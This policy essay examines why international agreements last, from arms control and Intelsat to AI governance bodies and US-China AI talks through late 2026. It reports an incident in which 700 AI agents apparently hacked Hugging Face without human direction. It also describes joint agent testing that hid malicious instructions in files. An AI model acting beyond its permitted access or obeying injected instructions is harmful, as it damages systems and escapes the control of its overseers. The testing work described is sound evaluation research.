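New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its inspections ended before its limits did. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but without inspections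 nobody outside Russia could be sure whether it had.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). American officials wanted a new treaty that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to negotiate. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The two sides also lost their data exchanges and the commission where they had discussed problems, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both countries seemed poised to deploy more weapons.

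Less demanding agreements survived. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that several Cold War agreements on preventing accidents and misunderstandings remain in force, including one from 1971, and that none of them restricts arsenals. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no steps towards limits. They repeated the statement that Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement has lasted four decades but does not commit governments to any specific action. Governments had last repeated it together in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

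### Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications system, began in 1964 under agreements that were meant to be temporary. The United States had the rockets and the satellites, and European governments did not want a permanent agreement while they were so far behind. The interim agreements gave Comsat, an American company, 61 percent of the ownership and the job of managing the system. They also required a report by the start of 1969 on permanent arrangements, which were intended to take effect a year later.

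The talks ran late, and the definitive agreements opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973. Meanwhile the interim rules stayed in force and the satellites kept working, so the delay did little damage. By then Intelsat had more than 70 members and a system that everyone used. The new terms were far from the American position. Comsat lost its management role after six years, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the governing board, and each member's ownership share would depend on its use of the system. The American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s.

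Koremenos's theory of renegotiation would predict much of this, since the parties postponed the hard questions until they knew more. But the United States also gave up control because it had little to lose by it. It wanted a Western-led system for Cold War reasons, and its companies kept winning most of the contracts.

Some early terms lasted. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up competing international systems, which helped protect its near-monopoly into the 1980s but also drove some members towards independence. The United States agreed to launch two French and German satellites in the 1970s only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. French officials used that condition to argue for a European rocket, which the European Space Agency developed as Ariane.

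American politics eventually ended Intelsat's intergovernmental arrangement. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private competitors to Intelsat were in the national interest, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that pressed Intelsat to privatise. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body still checks that the company serves countries that depend on it.

Without the interim deal, the United States would probably have run the system itself and signed separate contracts with foreign telephone authorities, as some American officials had first intended. Europeans would have had less say and might have built their own system sooner. The deal mainly affected who controlled the first global network, since satellites would have carried transatlantic telephone calls anyway.

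Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes using Intelsat as the model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. It argues that Intelsat is a closer match than the American atomic bomb project or the European physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" that several countries can build a strategically important technology together. In a later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought borrows heavily from Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

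Leicht doubts that the United States would accept such a deal today, because it no longer makes concessions to allies in return for modest help with its wider aims. The commitment problem would also be worse, because the members might build AGI before the renegotiation, whereas nothing irreversible happened during Intelsat's interim period.

### What held the agreements together

Inspections made less difference to how long agreements lasted than one might expect. The Washington Treaty held for fourteen years without inspections of fleets, partly because battleships are hard to hide. The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own figures, but scientists can measure the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

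The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections or other outside checks. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The convention failed in this, its largest test, but it remains in force and has 187 members.

Wasil and colleagues conclude from five security agreements that strong verification is essential, and they are probably right that agreements need it to achieve their aims. But the most important discoveries came from outside the inspections. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear sites in 2002, and a war exposed Iraq's. Inspections were useful mostly afterwards, because they gave governments an accepted way to follow up. An AI agreement might likewise depend on whistleblowers and foreign intelligence for its first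 warnings.

How members could change the rules seems to have mattered more. Intelsat recalculated each member's share as its use of the system changed, so a shift in power altered the votes without a new negotiation. The Washington ratio could change only if all five governments agreed, including those that would lose by it. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. After that, they needed a new agreement. Even a good procedure would probably not have saved New START, because one side wanted to bring in China and China refused.

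An agreement that fixes an unequal ranking can last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, which is at least as unequal as the Washington naval ratio. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left, but most other countries have stayed. Many of them benefit because the treaty also keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons, whereas Japan's admirals saw little benefit to Japan in a smaller fleet.

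Domestic interests help explain the direction of change in every case. Chemical companies came to profit from stricter ozone rules because they sold the substitutes. American satellite companies wanted to compete with Intelsat, and Congress sided with them. In Japan, the naval treaty mainly hurt officers whose political power was growing. An AI agreement would affect some of the world's richest companies, so a rule that gave them something to sell, such as safer models or testing services, might last longer than one that only restricted them.

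Most of the successful limits also left governments with an alternative. Navies could build cruisers, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and the INF Treaty still allowed missiles on ships and aircraft. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This is a serious warning for anyone hoping to limit advanced AI, which may have no substitute, but there have been too few such technologies to establish a general rule.

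### Using these cases to think about AI

Researchers looking for lessons for AI governance draw mostly on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so and found four main subjects: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The IAEA comes up often, usually with heavy qualifications. Researchers doubt that inspectors could track software as they track uranium, so several propose controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

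Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz's selection of works favours it. Hatz excluded works that did not engage with a nuclear case in enough depth or make recommendations for AI, so works that simply call the comparison misleading were unlikely to be among the 43 reviewed.

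Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. The Baruch Plan fits this conclusion well, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat's interim agreements fit it less well because both began by confirming an existing lead. The weaker parties seem to have accepted these agreements because they got something in return, such as civilian nuclear technology or a date for renegotiation.

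Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. Private companies develop it, it already has large economic value, and its military usefulness has no obvious limit, whereas extra warheads add little once a country can be sure of striking back. The danger of nuclear weapons was also plain after Hiroshima. Writing in 2021, they also described AI as more open and international than nuclear research was. That has become less true. Leicht notes that the United States and China have started to guard their leading models closely.

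A fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated much faster than a limit on uranium. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Negotiators setting such a limit could therefore learn more from the Montreal Protocol's adjustment votes than from the IAEA. Those votes apply only to chemicals already on the protocol's list, however, so an equivalent for AI could lower a threshold quickly but would still be slow to cover a new kind of danger.

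Historical cases support only cautious conclusions, because there are few of them and every estimate of what would have happened otherwise is a judgement. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early nuclear period as one observation, because a single large shock could have changed the outcome. RAND, an American research organisation, examined several historical models and found no perfect analogue for AI. People also study these cases because they are famous, so a fuller list of early efforts would probably include many more that had no lasting effect. For example, serious proposals for international control of aviation between the world wars achieved little, and few people now look to them for lessons, though Zaidi and Dafoe suggest they may be the next best comparison after nuclear weapons.

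Leicht draws the most pessimistic conclusion about early agreements. He expects governments to act on AI only after a shock, through narrow deals that leaders improvise in a crisis, and he thinks most work on preventive institutions is wasted. The cases support him on timing but not on the value of earlier work. Naval limits had to wait until the race became too expensive, and stronger nuclear inspections had to wait for Iraq. But the IAEA's board could act quickly in 1991 because governments had agreed on a broad text twenty years earlier, and when the ozone hole appeared, negotiators already had a conference to prepare for. Leicht himself recommends drafting short proposals in advance for leaders to use in an emergency. A clause in an existing agreement can serve the same purpose, with the advantage that governments have already consented to it.

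## The record of multilateral AI arrangements since 2019

The record since 2019 shows which AI bodies have changed their names or stopped doing their original work, and which of their words later laws have reused, but it is too short to show whether any of them will last for decades. Their survival so far is weak evidence that they will, because about nine in ten new international organisations have historically reached the age of ten. Wording can also take decades to matter, as the word "all" in the IAEA's model agreement did by becoming important only after twenty years, and no intergovernmental text on AI is even half that old.

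The table gives the position of each arrangement in December 2026.

| Arrangement and starting date | Form | Function | Traceable shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | In place; the OECD revised them in 2023 and 2024 | Continues as guidance for governments | Clear: several laws and a treaty reuse the definition of an AI system |
| Global Partnership on AI (expert forum), June 2020 | Merged into the OECD in 2024, keeping its name | Partly continues | Little |
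| G7 Hiroshima process (code for AI developers), May 2023 | In place; framework updated in May 2026 | Company reporting continues | Little so far |
| AI summits, November 2023 | Four so far, with a fifth due in June 2027 | Main subject has moved from safety to adoption | Mostly through the report and the network below |
| International AI Safety Report, May 2024 | Second edition in February 2026 | Continues | Some: its risk categories reappear in Chinese law |
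| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | In place under a new name since December 2025 | Partly continues | Australia has republished its guidance |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | Not yet started | None yet |
| UN scientific panel, August 2025 | Three-year remit | First report in July 2026 | Too early to judge |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | One more session, in May 2027 | Discussion among governments and others | Too early to judge |
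| Pax Silica (US-led supply chain group), December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Working groups planned | Too early to judge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led), July 2026 | 38 signatories by August 2026; ratification under way | Barely started | Too early to judge |

### The OECD definition and the Global Partnership

The OECD's AI Principles are not binding, but they have had the clearest influence on later law. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from them. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than the principles themselves. The 2019 version describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The United States copied this almost word for word into its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

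The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. Negotiators later dropped the list, and the final 2024 law closely follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023, under which an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The Council of Europe's convention uses nearly the same words.

The selection account has trouble explaining why European governments, which would have regulated AI anyway, gave up their own definition for the OECD's. The borrowed wording also constrains companies, since the word "infers" helps determine whether their software falls under the AI Act.

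However, the EU also influenced the OECD's definition. Most EU governments belong to the OECD, which revised the definition while they were negotiating the AI Act, partly so that the two texts would match. The definition also matters mainly for simple software that may or may not count as AI. An advanced model would count under any plausible wording, and the EU's strictest duties for such models depend on a threshold of computing power that the OECD's definition does not contain. The best example of an early arrangement shaping AI law therefore has little bearing on advanced AI.

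The Global Partnership on AI had less effect. Canada and France had wanted an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. In June 2020 they and 13 other founding members launched a looser forum of experts, with its secretariat at the OECD. It grew to 29 members, who agreed in July 2024 to merge it with the OECD's own work on AI. The name is still used, but the partnership lasted only four years as a separate body.

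The idea of a scientific panel did better. Two later bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, now do much of what Canada and France had in mind, though neither formally succeeded the partnership. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chaired one of the partnership's working groups, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. His standing in the field probably explains these appointments better than his work for the partnership does.

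### Forums that depend on their hosts

Each new host of the G7 or the AI summits can change the agenda. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima process, which produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD then built a framework for companies to report how they apply the code, and about twenty did so in the first round, in 2025.

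The G7 updated this framework in May 2026. A month later its leaders met at Évian in France, had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and adopted nine declarations. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The OECD's staff can keep the framework running without the leaders, much as organisation theorists would predict. But companies report voluntarily, and they may put less effort into their reports if no head of government seems interested.

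The summits have continued, but their subject has changed. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park, the AI Safety Summit, and both the United States and China signed its declaration, according to the American think tank CNAS (2024). France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain did not join the 58 countries that signed its closing statement, according to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and organised panels on using AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that delegates from over 100 countries attended and that the United States explicitly rejected global AI governance.

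Attendance grew as the summits moved away from their original purpose. This is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues, because a meeting that requires less of governments is easier to attend. But the wider agenda also reflects who hosted the summits. Many countries that were not at Bletchley are more concerned about access to AI than about the safety of models they do not build.

The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants it to establish stable processes for international dialogue and has included the safe use of AI in one of its two priorities, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the budget at about 6 million Swiss francs. To save money, Switzerland will not hold a meeting of heads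 of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. A cheaper summit is easier for the next host to repeat, but officials and ministers can seldom make the large commitments that leaders can. The summit will run back to back with a yearly AI conference held by the UN's telecommunications agency. If later hosts do the same, the series could gradually become part of the UN's calendar.

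The summits' declarations have had little visible effect on later rules. The summits also led to a set of company pledges, the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which have mattered more.

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, in February 2026, stressed the need for stronger international coordination (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). The assessment has outlasted the summits' focus on safety, probably because it depends on researchers and needs only modest government support.

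The International AI Safety Report divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (wider effects on society, such as job losses). Participants in a closed discussion in July 2026 observed that these three categories appear in Chinese AI law, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues that does not name the speakers. The discussion also covered California's reporting rules for AI companies, which draw on the report and on a study the state had commissioned.

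China's use of the categories is the more interesting case, because China did not have to adopt them and could have classified risks differently, for example by severity. But the evidence is second-hand, and a lawyer who had never heard of the report might also have separated deliberate misuse from accidents. Sharing the categories does not commit either country to reducing the risks. Their main use may come later, if Chinese and American officials need to compare records of AI incidents.

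### The network of AI safety institutes

The network shows what can happen to an arrangement when an important member's interests change. The American government convened the network's first meeting in November 2024, and two months later a new administration took office with much less interest in AI safety. The change of administration is the kind of independent evidence of changed interests needed to test the selection account.

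The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. None has left, but Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the network's name as well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that Britain had become the network's coordinator.

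The American account of the network's purpose has changed too. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. It also says that the network's early conclusions reflect much of the American institute's work. Stix expected something like this when she argued that better-resourced members would find it easier to set a common position.

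#### Joint testing

Joint testing is the most demanding thing the network does. Its third exercise examined AI agents, which can plan and use software tools as well as answer questions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the fraud and leakage tests worked:

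- The institutes collected tasks from public tests and rewrote some so that a model had to act. For example, a request for instructions became a request to do the job. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks.
- They translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi.
- Two AI models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file.
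- Two other models and human annotators then judged whether each response was safe. The institutes counted how often the models and the humans disagreed, to learn how far they could trust automatic judging.

The institutes aimed to improve the methods and did not try to rank the models. They had also learned from their previous exercise, which used only one model as a judge. This gives some support to Pierson's point about learning. Keohane's argument also applies, because few institutes could check an agent's behaviour in nine languages on their own. Members therefore have a practical reason to continue even if their governments care little about the network.

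The United States is not on the list of participants, although it helped lead the network's first joint exercise in 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) first appeared in July 2025, five months before the network changed its name, and the full report followed in January 2026. The exercise shows that joint testing continued after the change of American government, but it cannot show that testing on the same scale has continued under the network's new focus. Singapore AISI also describes a smaller joint evaluation with the South Korean institute, which tested whether agents leak data while doing routine work.

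#### Publications and their users

Since San Diego the network has mostly worked on guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the network published in February 2026. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and report enough detail for others to repeat it. They did not agree on whether an evaluation should be based on a risk model, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

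The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first full guidance document in July, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026) is for independent organisations that test language models with existing, automatically graded tests. It covers how to choose a test, compare models fairly and get a model's best performance, since a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

The guidance published so far is much narrower than the joint testing that came before it. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do before, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These are some of the areas that matter most for the dangers of advanced AI. The network may cover them later, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next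 priority.

Individual members have covered some of the gaps. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems instead of models alone. Canada's institute considered which results evaluators should publish and which they should withhold, such as details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised institutes with little money to start with light tests and run more thorough ones only when the results could change a decision. The EU's AI Office contributed to the same series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry.

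There is little sign yet that anyone relies on the network's guidance. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Department of Industry republished a summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Republishing the summary does not show that anyone uses the guidance, and Australia had helped to write it. The clearest borrowing is by the network itself, which built its guidance on a NIST draft and refers to testing requirements in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Five months is a short time for guidance to spread. Better evidence of reliance would be a regulator or a large buyer of AI requiring evaluators to follow it.

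Safety work has also continued under other names. By autumn 2026 the American institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that the institute developed with the company Scale AI to see how models handle requests that could serve good or bad purposes. About 30 leading models have been tested. But this is a national project, and other members of the network benefit only if the Americans share it.

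The network has partly succeeded, since it still exists and its members still do some useful work together. But it stayed acceptable to the United States in part by changing its declared purpose, and membership requires so little that leaving would free a member from almost no obligations.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council, it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, ratify it.

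The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories by late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, including three from member states. Even if all four had arrived the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027. A two-year wait is not unusually long, since the Kyoto Protocol took much longer to enter into force.

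A bigger doubt is how much difference the convention would make. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), parties have to apply it to public authorities but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, which it adopted before the convention opened for signature.

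For the EU, ratifying the convention mostly confirms what its own law already requires, and Downs and colleagues would call that shallow. The convention could do more in countries with few AI rules. Ratification could also make it harder for a later European government to weaken its rules. The United States signed in 2024 but is unlikely to ratify while its government rejects global governance of AI.

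### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel with a three-year remit. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states had a seat, and people from more than 170 countries took part, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l’IA à Genève*. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

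The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to the meeting, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Since governments will decide whether to renew the dialogue, it could survive mainly as a forum on development.

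The scientific panel has 40 members from all regions. Its first report estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This should make the panel easier to renew, since governments have less reason to oppose it. But others will have to turn its findings into rules.

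The UN has renewed forums of this kind before. After the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, it set up a yearly forum on digital development, which the General Assembly reaffirmed in December 2025. This suggests the dialogue could survive, but it does not mean that governments would give it any power.

### Two new groups led by China and the United States

China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. It aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing,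 just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that membership had grown to 38 by August. No G7 or EU country has joined.

This arrangement comes closer to a traditional international organisation than any other since 2019. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. It has a permanent secretariat in Shanghai and covers only civilian AI. An analysis in Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist, identifies weaknesses in the agreement: it has no standing body of independent experts, no binding way to settle disputes, and no limit on how much of the budget can come from one donor. China could therefore have much more influence than its single vote suggests.

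The organisation is still being set up. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it nine days later, according to Vesti.ru. It is unclear whether enough countries have ratified the agreement for it to take effect.

Some speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was for show and had no clear commitments. But the Business Times' *Waico* argues that it could influence how countries use AI without formal authority. That is plausible if it gives its members something they want. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and governments that train their officials on Chinese systems may later find Chinese standards easier to adopt.

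The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. By June 2026 its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories. On 15 November ten participants, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a second declaration on the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. Its text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups, including one on the security of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

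The State Department expects to award three grants under Pax Silica of between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a system for tracking shipments through Panama's ports. The system could give members a lasting reason to cooperate, since customs systems are difficult to replace once traders depend on them. But Pax Silica mainly deals with who can obtain and protect the technology, and so far it has had little to do with how developers test or control their models.

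### Whether rivalry weakens early choices

Rivalry makes it less likely that any of the early forums will become the main one. Pierson's expectations effect depends on governments believing that others will keep attending the same forum, and in the summer of 2026 ministers could choose among Évian, Geneva, Shanghai and Washington. The summits that began at Bletchley now compete for attention with two groups that can offer training, equipment or access to American technology.

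The wording of the early agreements has lasted better. China accepted G20 principles based on the OECD's, and Chinese law uses the safety report's risk categories. In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about new technologies, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Governments can share a vocabulary without trusting each other, and a common one saves effort for officials who have to work with both sides. However, participants in the July discussion warned that countries might split over standards for AI agents, a newer subject on which the early texts contain less wording to copy.

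Membership choices may become harder to reverse. China never belonged to the network of AI safety institutes. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative to pool methods for testing AI models. The longer the two groups develop separate tests, the more work it will take to combine them, even if relations improve. Competition for members may balance out, as in one of Page's urns, but each group's internal habits will probably reinforce themselves.

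The division is not complete. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then became a founder of the Chinese-led organisation, and Singapore, a Pax Silica member, was considering an invitation to join it too. In November China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. But Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese group could lose their place in Pax Silica. If it carries out the threat, membership of either group will become much harder to reverse. If it does not, governments can belong to both, and it will be hard for either group to impose strict rules on members who can turn to the other.

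## The record of United States–China talks on AI

The American and Chinese governments talked directly about AI while they were building rival groups. Their official AI talks stopped in 2024 and resumed in 2026, under a different American president and in a different forum. This history is a good test of whether the content of an arrangement can outlast the forum that produced it.

### Geneva and Lima

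Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

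The meeting achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched delegations, saying that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This contrast may be too simple, since China also sent officials from its science, industry and internet agencies. But the head of its delegation ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so China may well have seen the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

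Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

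Downs and colleagues would call this commitment shallow. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022. But China had not made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

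### The gap in 2025

No second round of the Geneva talks seems to have taken place. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the talks then being planned would be the first official ones on AI under President Trump. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that little cooperation had followed the Lima statement.

Officials did not schedule another meeting in the Geneva channel after the first, though neither government appears to have announced the channel's end or withdrawn the statement. In the terms of the survival studies, the channel fell into disuse.

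The two governments were still talking in 2025, but mostly about a trade war. They held regular trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. The AI talks moved into these consultations, which had reached their eighth round by September 2026.

### How the talks restarted

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable of cyberattacks that the company withheld it from the public. Trump visited Beijing the following month, and he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). Bessent said the two countries would work out a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

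Progress was slow at first. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) noted that the governments had announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an incident that month that gave them a new reason to cooperate, in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human direction. It also describes a new dispute. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless.

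Bessent and He held the first session of the new dialogue during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then met at the White House. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) report that both governments announced another round, to be held by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

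The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Chinese statements still refer to artificial intelligence.

The governments did not publish a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they also had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists these among the questions for November. It calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what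 to do if one side fails to report. It also calls for bringing in more countries.

In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a similar but less demanding programme. He said the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November. By early December neither government seemed to have published an account of that round.

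### From "control" to "involved"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
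| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or "major" operations |
| Role of humans | "Control" | "Involved" |
| American record | Written White House readout | Television interview with Bessent |
| Chinese record | Official summary with the same point | General statement on keeping AI under human control |
| Published means of checking | None | None |

The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions but may set a weaker requirement for each one. Controlling a decision means being able to make it or stop it, but an officer who has a few seconds to approve a list of targets is arguably "involved" even without that control.

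The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes Bessent describing the scope in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second would not if a person had launched the operation that sent the drone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same problem of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

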